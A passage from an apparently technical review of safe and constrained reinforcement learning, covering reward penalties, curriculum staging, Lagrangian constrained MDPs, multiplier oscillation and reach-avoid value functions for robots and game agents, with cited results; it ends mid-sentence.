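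On the line, a robot that only compares its current and next positions behaves like an agent with γ = 0. Moving from 3 to 4 brings it one unit closer but adds a penalty of w/2, so it stops at x = 3 whenever w is above 2. The agent stops when w exceeds 2 at γ = 0, 28.9 at γ = 0.9 and 343 at γ = 0.99. Looking further ahead lets a learning agent take into account the rewards beyond the penalty that stops a force-driven robot, but it also makes the agent more willing to cross the hazard.

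In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) chose the ratio of repulsion to attraction by experiment. They drove CARMEL, a 125 kg robot, head-on at a small obstacle at full speed and looked for the ratio at which it only just avoided the obstacle. They settled on an average of 0.8 for all their tests.

Koren and Borenstein, who abandoned the method, found other problems besides dead ends. The robot could turn away from a doorway it had room to pass through, because the two door posts together pushed it back. It also swung from side to side near walls, and in a narrow corridor the swings grew until it crashed. Their condition for stable motion becomes harder to meet as the robot speeds up or as repulsion grows relative to attraction, so strengthening the repulsion to prevent collisions can help cause one.

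*Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* describes a better field, with no local minima even in a cluttered space, but the robot's surroundings must be known in advance.

Obstacles still cause problems for learning systems that optimise only the next reward. In *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017) trained an agent to move blocks around a board on written instructions. They rewarded it for reducing the distance to the goal, but noted that this reward can mislead an agent that must first move away from the goal to get around an obstacle. Their shaping was potential-based, but the theorem showing that such shaping is harmless applies to total reward, and their agent maximised immediate reward.

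They therefore added a second term that favoured the actions in recorded demonstrations. Agents that started from a policy imitating the demonstrations and then trained with both terms finished an average of 3.60 block widths from the goal. Agents trained without demonstrations finished an average of 5.45 block widths away, hardly better than the 5.95 of an agent that stopped immediately. Blocked paths are only one possible reason for these errors, since the agent also had to understand the instructions.

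### Stuck learners and policies that freeze

An agent that stays at x = 3 may be there for either of two reasons, and they call for different repairs.

With w = 40, no detour and γ = 0.9, standing still is the best policy, so better exploration or longer training would only make the agent more likely to stay put, as with the cars whose rewards made parking optimal. The designer has to change the reward or the discount factor, or accept that the agent shouldn't cross.

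At γ = 0.99, standing still incurs about seven times the penalty of crossing, but an agent may never learn to cross. Its first three steps earn −26, −45 and −24, compared with −7 for each step it stays at the start. If it turns back during them, it has taken the penalty without reaching the target. Without discounting, even a perfect crossing has a lower total reward than standing still until the fifteenth step. An agent that has made only a few clumsy attempts therefore has good reason to stop trying, even though crossing would earn more in the long run. Here the designer should help the agent explore rather than change the reward.

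To tell the two cases apart, one can take a trajectory that completes the task, from a person or a conventional motion planner, and score it with the training reward and discount factor. If it scores lower than standing still, the reward is at fault. If it scores higher, the agent is stuck in a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves. Without the missing weights, nobody outside the project can run this test for the robot arms that stayed safe but never reached the target.

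### Teaching the task before the penalties

If a learner is stuck, it can help to leave out the secondary reward terms until it can do the basic task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward into a base part for the task and a second part for how the robot should behave, such as moving gently. The agent first trains on the base part alone. Once its policy has learned to pick actions with high value by the agent's own estimates, training switches to the full reward. The system stores both versions of the reward for every past step, so it can reuse the old experience after the switch.

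On simulated control tasks with a penalty for large actions, ordinary agents often minimised the penalty and ignored the task. The staged agents did better, especially when the penalty had a high weight. When the researchers erased the policy's network at the switch, performance fell sharply on the tasks they checked, while erasing the stored experience made little difference. The method therefore seems to work because the agent already has a policy that reaches the rewarding states at the switch.

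Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, refined the method. Training now switches to the full reward when progress on the base task levels off, and the weight w on the behaviour terms rises gradually to its target. The full reward is (1 − w) times the base part plus w times the behaviour part. On four tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, with penalties for jerky and effortful movement, agents trained this way with a target weight of 0.25 had a success rate of 97.6 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent for agents trained on the full reward throughout. For a mobile robot, the average success rate across three target weights was 65.8 per cent, compared with 52.4 per cent for training on the full reward throughout. Each result comes from three training runs.

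At a target weight of 0.75, both kinds of agent ended near zero on the arm tasks. This is consistent with the full reward no longer favouring the task, in which case learning the task first would not prevent the failure.

The mobile robot is a clearer case. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching its goal, which ends the run, and smaller rewards at each step for smooth driving, the right speed and staying near a planned path. At w = 0.5, those smaller rewards can add up to 0.75 per step, so 14 good steps are worth more than reaching the goal. When Freitag and colleagues also reduced the goal reward as w rose, one of their two algorithms stopped learning the task, and they concluded that pursuing only the behaviour terms had become the better policy. Staging hadn't solved the problem because the agent wasn't stuck on a worse policy. They fixed the reward by keeping the goal reward at full size.

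The 2024 paper acknowledges that a policy that succeeds in the first stage sometimes deteriorates in the second. It also cites an earlier three-stage curriculum whose own researchers found it largely ineffective. Neither Freitag paper includes a test of the method on a physical robot.

Neither paper staged a collision penalty. The mobile robot has to avoid obstacles, but its reward has no collision term because preliminary tests suggested that such a penalty mainly hindered exploration. Instead, a collision ends the run. The evidence for staging therefore concerns problems such as jerky movement and wasted effort, which a robot can reduce while keeping roughly the same route.

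Avoiding a hazard often requires a different route. If the point on the line first trains with w = 0, it learns to drive straight through the hazard. As w rises towards 25 at γ = 0.99, driving through remains the best policy until w passes 19.7. After that the detour is better (−59.6 against −70.2 at w = 25), but the agent has to discover eight steps that it has had no reason to try. Staging could leave the agent stuck on the route through the hazard instead of at the start. The agent would also run into the hazard throughout the first stage, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so with a real arm near a fragile object.

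## Three constraints, 343 weightings, and constraints kept apart from the reward

The robot arm had one obstacle to avoid, and its designer already had to balance three weights. Many tasks have several requirements, and each one adds another weight. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly good weights become hard to find as requirements increase. They wanted a practical way to train video game characters.

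In their test, an agent crosses an arena to reach a green tile. It has to look at a marker at least 90 per cent of the time. It may spend at most 1 per cent of its time in lava and at most 1 per cent with its energy used up. The hand-weighted reward is

R′ = R − w₁ × (not looking) − w₂ × (in lava) − w₃ × (out of energy)

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the current step and 0 otherwise. R gives the agent 1 for reaching the tile, plus a small shaping reward for progress towards it.

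Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. They trained an agent for three million steps on each combination.

| Requirements | Weightings tried | Weightings that met every requirement and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

With the marker alone, all seven agents looked at it often enough. Lava interferes with the main task much more, and only two of the 49 pairs of weights worked (0.10 with 2.0, and 0.25 with 1.0). If the success rate had stayed at 2 in 49, the largest search, over 343 weightings, would have found 14 good ones. A search over five requirements would take 16,807 training runs.

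Some weighting might still work even though none of the 343 did, because seven values per weight make a coarse grid and training can fail even with a good reward. A policy can meet all three requirements, since Roy and colleagues later trained agents that met these and two more. Those agents trained for ten million steps, though, so comparing them with the 343 isn't quite fair.

### Limits in place of weights

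The later agents learned in a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task, with its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The constrained version adds cost functions C₁, C₂, … and a limit d₁, d₂, … for each. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, and J_k(π) is its expected total cost of type k. A policy that stays within every cost limit is *feasible*. The reward ranks only feasible policies, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much progress is worth a step in lava.

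Most algorithms for this problem use the Lagrangian, which folds the limits back into one formula:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k [J_k(π) − d_k]

Each λ_k is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the system records the reward and the costs of each step.
2. The algorithm improves the policy on the reward R − Σ λ_k C_k, holding the multipliers fixed.
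3. It estimates each J_k from recent steps.
4. It changes each multiplier to λ_k + β[J_k − d_k], or to zero if the result is negative. β is a step size.

A multiplier therefore rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. If β is 10 and the agent spends 6 per cent of its steps in lava against a limit of 1 per cent, the multiplier rises by 10 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 0.5. If the agent then avoids lava completely, the multiplier falls by only 0.1 per update, so it takes five updates to undo that one increase. Tighter limits make this imbalance worse, and with a limit of zero the multiplier can never fall.

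The reward in step 2 has the same form as the hand-weighted one, but the algorithm finds the weights during a single training run.

### Constraints as frequencies

Limits can be hard to choose too. If a cost function measures the force on a joint, for example, few people know what total to allow. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier project in which researchers first had to train an unconstrained agent to find the usual range of costs. Roy's team avoids this by setting each cost to 1 when an unwanted event happens and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the fraction of steps on which the event happens, so the designer can write the limit as a percentage.

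| Event | Limit in the arena | Limit in a larger game world |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | 10% of steps | 10% of steps |
| Off the ground | 40% of steps | 40% of steps |
| In lava | 1% of steps | 0.1% of steps |
| Energy below the minimum | 1% of steps | 1% of steps |
| Above the speed limit | 1% of steps | not used |
| Reaching the goal | at least 99% of runs | at least 80% of runs |

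These numbers are much easier to understand than a penalty of 0.25. An agent can still exploit them by waiting on safe ground, which lowers the fraction of steps in lava. An agent that needs three steps in lava to reach the tile could meet the 1 per cent limit by making the run last 300 steps.

The training system is based on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. It updates the policy every 200 steps in the arena but the multipliers only every 2,000, using the latest 2,000 steps. In preliminary tests, frequent updates based on older data made the multipliers overshoot. The system also keeps separate value estimates for the reward and each cost, so the estimates don't go out of date when a multiplier changes.

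Roy and colleagues also normalised the multipliers so that all the weights, including the one on the main reward, add up to 1. To test this, they gave an agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. Training stayed stable with normalisation, but without it the multiplier kept growing until the value estimates diverged and performance collapsed.

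Normalising the weights can leave too little weight on the task reward. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of an underlying parameter. If the reward's parameter is 0 and each of five constraints has a parameter of 3, the reward gets 1/(1 + 5e³), or about 1 per cent, of the total weight.

The other change therefore makes success a constraint too. If the agent reaches the goal too rarely, the multiplier on success rises. When that multiplier exceeds the main reward's own weight, the system uses it as the weight instead, so the agent gets dense feedback on its progress as well as a rare signal for arriving.

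The agents solved the task and respected the limit when they had one constraint at a time. When all five applied at once, an ordinary Lagrangian agent respected the limits but failed the task entirely, like the cars that stayed parked. Adding the success constraint let agents meet all five limits and reach the goal, and sharing its multiplier with the main reward made them learn much faster. The full method also worked in the larger world with four constraints, although training took up to 50 million steps.

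So automatic weighting alone didn't solve the problem. The agent also needed a requirement to reach the goal, strong enough to push it through policies that broke the other limits. Some of the 343 failures therefore probably happened because agents got stuck in poor policies, rather than because the reward had the wrong optimum.

The method has no good way to handle a goal that can't be reached within the limits. If success and safety are both constraints, the penalty for missing each keeps growing, and the algorithm's settings determine the compromise. If success isn't a constraint, the agent can abandon the goal to stay safe, but it may also abandon the goal when a safe route exists.

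### When a large penalty is enough

A fixed penalty can work if the designer wants the agent never to fail. Massiani, Heim and colleagues proved this for deterministic systems in *Safe Value Functions* (2021). They start from the fact that an agent can be doomed before it fails. A robot that has driven off a shelf hasn't hit the floor yet, but no action can save it. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever.

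Suppose that every doomed state leads to failure within T steps. There is then a finite penalty above which every optimal policy stays in the viability kernel and earns as much as any safe policy could. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the optimal policies. A sufficient penalty is anything above

[r(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + Δ/γ − V] / γ^T

The first term, in which r is the highest reward per step in a doomed state, is an upper bound on the reward the agent can collect before it fails. Δ is the highest immediate reward for an action that doesn't keep the agent in the viability kernel, minus the lowest for one that does. V is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any state in the kernel. Dividing by γ^T offsets discounting, because the penalty may arrive T steps after the fatal mistake.

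That division can make the required penalty very large. In a continuous-time version of the shelf, the robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling. Crossing the shelf takes 5 units, and each unit of delay shrinks a reward to 37 per cent of its value. The penalty for hitting the floor must exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit, 39 if it lasts 3, and 295 if it lasts 5. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the robot as soon as failure becomes unavoidable, which here is when it leaves the shelf.

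In their satellite simulation, shaping raises this threshold. The satellite has to settle at a certain height without crashing or drifting out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the target state and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough. If the designer instead gives a reward of 1 whenever the satellite is near the right height, whatever its speed, the penalty has to reach 111, because the satellite can collect that reward on its way to a crash. A different shaping reward, which subtracts reward for high speed and thruster use, raises the threshold to 136.

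*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a similar threshold, also by assuming that unsafe actions lead to failure within a fixed number of steps. According to *ROSARL* (2023), the penalty needed also depends on the largest expected number of steps before a run ends.

But the designer rarely knows the quantities in the formula, and an excessive penalty can stop the agent from exploring. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still works when a neural network approximates the values. Their theorem also doesn't cover tasks such as driving, where some risk remains whatever the agent does.

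### Why a fixed weighting can fail

When the limit is above zero, a penalty may be unable to replace the constraint. In another of Massiani and colleagues' examples, the agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one that earns 1 and then leads to failure. The limit allows the agent to take the risky action with a probability of up to 10 per cent. If the penalty is below 10, the best policy always takes the risk, and if it is above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 100 per cent gives the same return, so no penalty makes 10 per cent the only best choice.

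In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same difficulty in a task with no hazard. An agent moves between a central room and two side rooms. It can stay in either side room indefinitely, but it can't stay in the central room. It must spend at least a third of its time in each side room and otherwise as much time as possible in the central room. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability at every step solves the task, and the agent then spends a third of its time in each room.

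Now give the central room a reward of 1 per step and the side rooms weights of λ₁ and λ₂.

| Weights | What maximises the weighted reward |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | returning to the centre every other step, which leaves at most a quarter of the time for one of the side rooms |
| One above 1 and above the other | staying in that side room forever |
| Both exactly 1 | any policy at all |

The right policy ties for the highest score only when all policies tie, so the weights give the agent no reason to choose it. In the first section, the compromise that scored 4 and 4 was worse than a mixture of the extremes, so no weighting made it the best choice. Here the compromise is exactly as good as a mixture of the extremes, so a weighting can at best make it tie with them.

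This is consistent with a well-known result. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) proves that, with flexible enough policies, the best multipliers give almost exactly the best return possible under the constraints. The agent can know that return without knowing which of the tied policies achieves it.

The theory explains only part of the results of Roy and colleagues' search, because two of the 49 pairs of weights worked. An agent that never touches lava also meets a 1 per cent limit, so a large penalty may produce an acceptable policy even if it can't produce the best one.

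Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the three-room task by continuing to update the multipliers after training. Their policy takes both the state and the current multipliers as inputs. When the agent has visited a room too little, that room's multiplier rises until the policy sends the agent there, so the multipliers record how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. If some policy can exceed every requirement by a margin, this procedure meets all of them in the long run with probability one, and the reward comes close to the best possible. In a harder version with four regions, all 100 test runs met their targets.

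That guarantee suits a patrol robot, which can make up for neglecting a room by visiting it later. It is less suitable for a robot near a vase, because being careful later won't repair a broken vase.

### Multipliers that swing back and forth

In the three-room task, ordinary Lagrangian training never converges. When a room's multiplier passes 1, the agent learns to stay in that room, the multiplier falls, and the agent learns to leave again. The final policy therefore depends on when training stops.

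Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that most guarantees for this kind of training apply to a mixture of all the policies it produced. Using the mixture requires storing every policy and picking one at random. The constraints then hold on average over the random choice, but the chosen policy may violate them badly.

Lu and colleagues prove guarantees for the final policy instead. They add a small reward for randomness, which breaks ties between policies. This could help in the three-room task, for example. Every room offers two actions, so at weights of 1 and 1 the most random policy takes each with probability one half, which is the correct solution. For their fastest simple algorithm, the bound on training time grows about elevenfold each time the tolerated error halves. The proofs cover policies stored in tables or built from fixed features,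 but not the neural networks that most robots and game characters use.

Researchers working with neural networks have mostly tried to damp the swings. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) borrows a method from control engineering. The usual multiplier adds up past violations, so it reacts late and then stays high for too long. The paper's version also responds to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. It reduced the swings and set a new record on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards.

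But the method has more settings to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) points out. *LOCU* (2026) reports that training with several constraints is still sensitive to these settings, and that ordinary Lagrangian training is sensitive to the starting multipliers and step sizes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial text, describes the underlying trade-off, in which a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the agent break its limits and one that reacts too strongly makes it overcautious.

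Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace some of the oscillation to the Lagrangian itself, which is linear in λ for a fixed policy. The exact best response for λ is therefore zero when the agent respects the limit and the highest permitted value when it doesn't. They changed the formula to avoid this all-or-nothing response, and their agents met the limit on average cost in all six settings tested. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also reports smaller swings, using a controller that estimates and corrects for disturbances, but leaves physical robots to future work. Researchers have made oscillation more manageable, but no method has yet removed the need for tuning.

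### Average costs and rare disasters

Even perfectly stable training enforces only the limit the designer wrote, usually a limit on expected cost. An agent that incurs a cost of 250 in one run out of ten and none in the others meets an expected-cost limit of 25. Such a limit may be fine for wear on a motor, but not for collisions.

One remedy is to limit the probability of exceeding a cost budget, or the average cost of the worst runs, instead of the average cost over all runs. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) allows either limit by adding the cost so far to the agent's state and penalising the agent once that cost exceeds the budget.

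The penalty can also be infinite. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent has used up its budget, to make violations almost impossible. The paper's own method uses a bounded shaping term, the change in a potential that depends on the budget. This makes it possible to prove limits on both lost reward and total violation, but gives up the stricter aim.

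Other researchers set a constraint for each state, so each state needs its own multiplier. A neural network can supply these multipliers, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that such networks make the oscillation worse. The networks can also mistakenly penalise safe places near a hazard, which the robot arm's hand-written penalty was designed to do. The paper proposes a way to stabilise the network.

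In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) handle a limit of zero violations by filtering actions. Before the agent acts, the system checks whether the action would break a rule, and if so, it tries the agent's next choice. This guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, as long as a permitted action always exists, which isn't the case for a robot already falling off a shelf.

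### The limits that someone still has to choose

With all of these methods, the designer still has to write cost functions and limits, which means deciding, for example, that lava matters, where it begins and why spending 1 per cent of steps in it is acceptable. Limits do have an advantage over weights, because "at most 1 per cent of steps in lava" keeps its meaning when the designer adds another requirement. In his later thesis, Roy concluded that reward specification has no universal solution and that designers must choose tools to suit each application.

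Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that performance is highly sensitive to the multiplier, which is a good reason to let an algorithm set it. The limit also needs care. Quint and colleagues used an expected cost limit of 25 for twelve Safety Gym tasks. Under that limit, an ordinary Lagrangian agent achieved 92 per cent of an unconstrained agent's return on one task and less than 3 per cent on five others.

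The limit was only partly responsible for the lost return. Quint and colleagues also trained agents with an extra input from a small automaton, a rule-checking program that tracked how close the agent was to a hazard. When a simulated car had to push a box in the harder of two layouts, this input raised its return from 2.5 to 25.6 per cent of the unconstrained level, and violations fell slightly. On three of the twelve tasks, though, even agents with this input earned less than 4 per cent of the unconstrained return.

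## Value functions defined by reaching and avoiding

Lagrangian training sets the penalty weights automatically, but it still adds up rewards and penalties over a run. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) replaces that sum with a state value that depends on how near the agent gets to its target and how near it comes to failure on the way.

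The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, a branch of control theory that calculates the starting states from which a system can reach a target safely. Its usual methods divide the state space into a grid, which grows so fast with the number of state variables that these methods become impractical beyond about five. Hsu and colleagues wanted to use reinforcement learning to approximate the same set of starting states for larger systems.

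### A score without a sum

The designer supplies two *margin functions*. The target margin l(s) is zero or negative inside the target set and positive outside it, so it can be a distance to the target. The safety margin g(s) is positive inside the avoid set and zero or negative outside it. Lower is better for both. A trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … has the score

min over t of max{ l(s_t), g(s₀), g(s₁), …, g(s_t) }

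For each time t, the maximum is the worst of the numbers in the braces. It is zero or negative only if the agent is in the target at time t and has not entered the avoid set by then. The score is the lowest of these maximums over all times, so it is zero or negative exactly when the trajectory succeeds at the reach-avoid task. The value V(s) is the lowest score that any policy can achieve from state s.

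Suppose a robot moves along a row of five tiles. Tile 5 is the target and tile 2 is a hazard. At each step, the robot can move one tile or stay where it is. Both margins, l and g, are measured in tiles. Tile 3 has l = 2 because the target is two tiles away, and g = −1 because the hazard is one tile away. The target tile has l = −1 and the hazard tile has g = 1.

From tile 1, the robot can avoid the hazard forever by staying put or reach the target by driving through the hazard, but it can't do both. Hsu and colleagues point out that, because of cases like this, a designer can't solve the reaching and avoiding problems separately and keep the states that appear in both answers.

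### The reach-avoid Bellman equation

A Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. For the reach-avoid score, it is

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over a of V(s′) } }

where s′ is the state that follows action a. It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- **The inner minimum, over actions,** is the best value the agent can get by carrying on.
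- **The minimum with l(s)** compares carrying on with stopping now, and keeps the better of the two.
- **The maximum with g(s)** overrides the result if the present state is unsafe, however good the future looks.

At tile 5, stopping gives −1, so V = −1. At tile 4, carrying on gives −1, which is better than the distance of 1, and the safety margin of −2 doesn't change this, so V = −1. Tile 3 also gets −1. At tile 2, carrying on would give −1, but the safety margin of 1 overrides it, so V = 1. At tile 1, the best the robot can do is carry on through tile 2, so V = 1.

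This equation has a flaw that matters for learning. Suppose the agent wrongly estimates that tile 1 has a value of −1. Staying put leads back to tile 1, so the equation gives max{−1, min{4, −1}} = −1, and the mistake confirms itself. Hsu and colleagues therefore added a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) max{ l(s), g(s) } + γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over a of V(s′) } }

They interpret γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ the run ends immediately, in which case the agent succeeds only if it is already in the target. At γ = 0.9, the false estimate of −1 at tile 1 becomes 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 after one update, then −0.05, then 0.355, and it keeps rising towards the correct discounted value of 1.48. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the equation has only one solution.

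| Tile | l | g | V, no discount | V, γ = 0.9 | V, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1.48 | 2.68 |
| 2 (hazard) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.52 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| 5 (target) | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

At γ = 0.6, tile 3 has a positive value even though the robot can reach the target safely from there. Hsu and colleagues prove that the opposite error never occurs, because every state with a discounted value of zero or less belongs to the true reach-avoid set. Raising γ never removes any of these states, and as γ approaches 1 they fill the true set, provided that the set has an interior and V is not flat where it crosses zero. Lowering γ can therefore only make the method more cautious about which states it labels safe, whereas with an ordinary sum of rewards it can make a risky route look better than a safe one.

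The guarantee doesn't cover the agent's choices in states with a positive value. Suppose walls force the robot at tile 1 to climb three rows to get around the hazard. At γ = 0.9, the first tile of that detour has a value of 2.52, and the hazard has a value of 1.20. The policy with the lowest value therefore drives through the hazard, even though a safe route exists. At γ = 0.99, the value of the detour's first tile is −0.54, and the robot takes the detour.

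The theorem also assumes an exact solution and a deterministic environment. Q-learning finds that solution if it stores the values in a finite table, keeps trying every action in every state, and reduces its learning rate at a suitable pace. (The paper's learning rule has a maximum over next actions where it should have a minimum, as in the paper's Bellman equation.) For a real robot, the table is an approximation because it divides continuous motion into cells.

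### Reach-avoid values against a sum of costs

Hsu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary Q-learning on a point that drifts upwards at a constant speed and can steer only left, right or straight on. The point has to enter a target box without touching three obstacles. The ordinary Q-learning agent minimised a sum of costs, with −1 for being in the target and a penalty ρ for being in an obstacle.

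With ρ = 1, the ordinary agent learned a reasonable policy, but its routes often passed close to the obstacles. With ρ = 0.1, it learned much more slowly. The reach-avoid agent had a higher final success rate than the ordinary agent with the better penalty, and it kept its distance from the obstacles because its score includes the safety margin.

In a second layout, two thin obstacles blocked the middle of the space. The ordinary agent succeeded only when it started near the target. Ending each run at a collision helped at the sides, but the agent still hit the obstacles in the middle. The reach-avoid agent made mistakes only near the upper edge of the region from which success was possible.

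Hsu and colleagues conclude that a sum of costs is only a proxy for the task. Their results show that the sum they tested needed careful tuning, but they did not compare their method with the best sum available. They used γ = 0.95 for the ordinary agent and 0.9999 for their own, which gave the ordinary agent an effective horizon of only about 20 steps. In most of these tests, the ordinary agent's runs also continued after a collision, so it could hit an obstacle and still collect the reward for the target.

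The new method needs tuning too. Training that starts at γ = 0.99 converges extremely slowly, so for several of their systems Hsu and colleagues started at 0.8 and raised γ in stages to 0.999999.

### When a neural network stores the values

A table of values is too large for most robots, so Hsu and colleagues also trained neural networks to estimate the values. They then ran each learned policy in simulation to check whether the outcomes matched the network's predictions. A *false success* is a state from which the network predicts a safe arrival but the policy fails. A *false failure* is one from which the policy arrives safely despite a predicted failure.

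| System | State variables | False-success rate (%) | False-failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that can turn tightly | 3 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Car with a wider turn | 3 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| Attacking car against defending car | 6 | 23.3 | 6.7 |

The theorem rules out false successes when the values are exact, but with the network they were more common than false failures in all four systems. The network therefore loses the guarantee, and it does worse on the larger systems, which are the reason to use one.

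Because the network may be wrong, Hsu and colleagues use a simulator to check each action before the robot carries it out. If the simulation shows that the learned reach-avoid policy could still reach the target safely after the action, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, it follows the learned policy instead. With a perfect simulator, this check lowers the false-success rate to zero, because the robot relies only on runs that have already succeeded in simulation. The network only generates candidate routes, so the safety guarantee comes from the simulator.

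In the game between two cars, the attacker tries to reach a target while the defender tries to catch it. A simulated run is reliable only if the other car behaves as it did in the simulation. Hsu and colleagues took starting positions from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender in simulation, and searched up to 59,049 sequences of defensive moves in each of two rounds. They found a defence that beat the attacker for 33 per cent of these positions.

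### Hazards after the goal

The reach-avoid score ignores everything that happens after the agent reaches the target. That suits a car that only has to get to a certain point in an intersection, but not an aircraft that enters its assigned airspace and then crashes. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, extended the approach to this case, which they call reach-always-avoid. In the notation of Hsu and colleagues, where a negative value means success, the score becomes

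max{ lowest l over the whole run, highest g over the whole run }

One can provably find the best value in two stages. In the first, one calculates V_A(s), the lowest worst-case safety margin that the agent can maintain from state s onwards, without considering the target. In the second, one solves the ordinary reach-avoid equation with l(s) replaced by max{l(s), V_A(s)}. A target state then counts only if the agent can stay safe after reaching it. If tile 5 were icy and the robot always slid from it into a pit, V_A would be positive there, so the tile would no longer count as a target.

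A similar method handles two goals that the agent may visit in either order. Let V₁(s) and V₂(s) be the best target margins the agent can reach for each goal separately. The new target margin is

min{ max{l₁(s), V₂(s)}, max{l₂(s), V₁(s)} }

which is zero or negative when the agent is at one goal and can still reach the other.

These tasks also require memory. Suppose the goals are at opposite ends of the row and the robot starts in the middle. If its policy depends only on the current tile, the robot turns the same way every time it is in the middle, so it can't visit both ends. Sharpless and colleagues therefore add the best target margin and the worst safety margin reached so far to the state. For two goals, they add the best margin so far for each. They prove that remembering more about the past would not improve the best policy. Longer instructions need more memory, which temporal-logic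 methods provide.

The DOHJ-PPO algorithm learns both stages at the same time. In tests against ten other methods, with simulated robots and an F-16, it came first or second on every task. Most of the other methods often met one objective, but few met both on the harder tasks.

The proofs assume that the environment responds deterministically. If its responses are random, averaging values can hide failures. For example, if an action leads to a value of −3 half the time and 1 the other half, the average of −1 looks like success, even though the value of 1 means failure. Sharpless and colleagues tested their method with noise in the motion of a simulated two-legged runner. In the reach-always-avoid task, it beat the next-best method by 8 to 22 per cent at moderate noise levels. At the highest level, all the methods did equally badly.

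### Arriving on the least fuel

Many policies may reach a target safely, and the designer may want the one with the lowest total cost. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) addresses the problem of minimising the total cost up to arrival, on condition that the agent arrives and never enters the avoid set.

The usual approach combines arrival and fuel in one weighted reward. Suppose a drone has two safe routes. The fast one takes 5 steps and uses 3 units of fuel per step, or 15 in total. The slow one takes 20 steps and uses half a unit per step, or 10 in total, so it is the right answer. Let the drone earn R on arrival and lose 1 for each unit of fuel. At γ = 0.9, the returns are

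fast: 0.656R − 12.29

slow: 0.135R − 4.39

stay put: 0

The slow route beats the fast one only if R is below about 15.1, but it beats staying put only if R is above about 32.5, so no value of R makes it the best choice. If R is below 18.7 the drone stays put, and if R is higher it takes the fast route.

Discounting causes the problem in this example. Without it, any R above 10 gives the right answer. At γ = 0.99, only values between about 11 and 42 do. But a designer who doesn't already know the routes can't tell whether such a range exists or how wide it is.

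Limiting fuel in a constrained Markov decision process has a similar problem. A limit of 8 units rules out both routes. A limit of 20 allows both, and the drone takes the fast one because arriving sooner earns a higher discounted reward. It takes the slow route only if the limit is at least 10 but below 15, and a drone that starts farther away needs a different limit.

### A fuel budget inside the state

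The method of So and colleagues, RC-PPO, turns the limit into something the algorithm can search for. It adds two quantities to the state. A safety flag y starts at −1 and changes permanently to 1 if the agent enters the avoid set. A budget z starts at a chosen amount and falls by the cost of each step. The new target margin is

max{ l(s), C × y, −z }

where C is a positive constant. The margin is zero or negative only if the agent is in the target, has never entered the avoid set and has not overspent its budget. So and colleagues prove that the cheapest safe policy corresponds to the smallest starting budget from which the agent can reach this new target.

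The algorithm has two phases:

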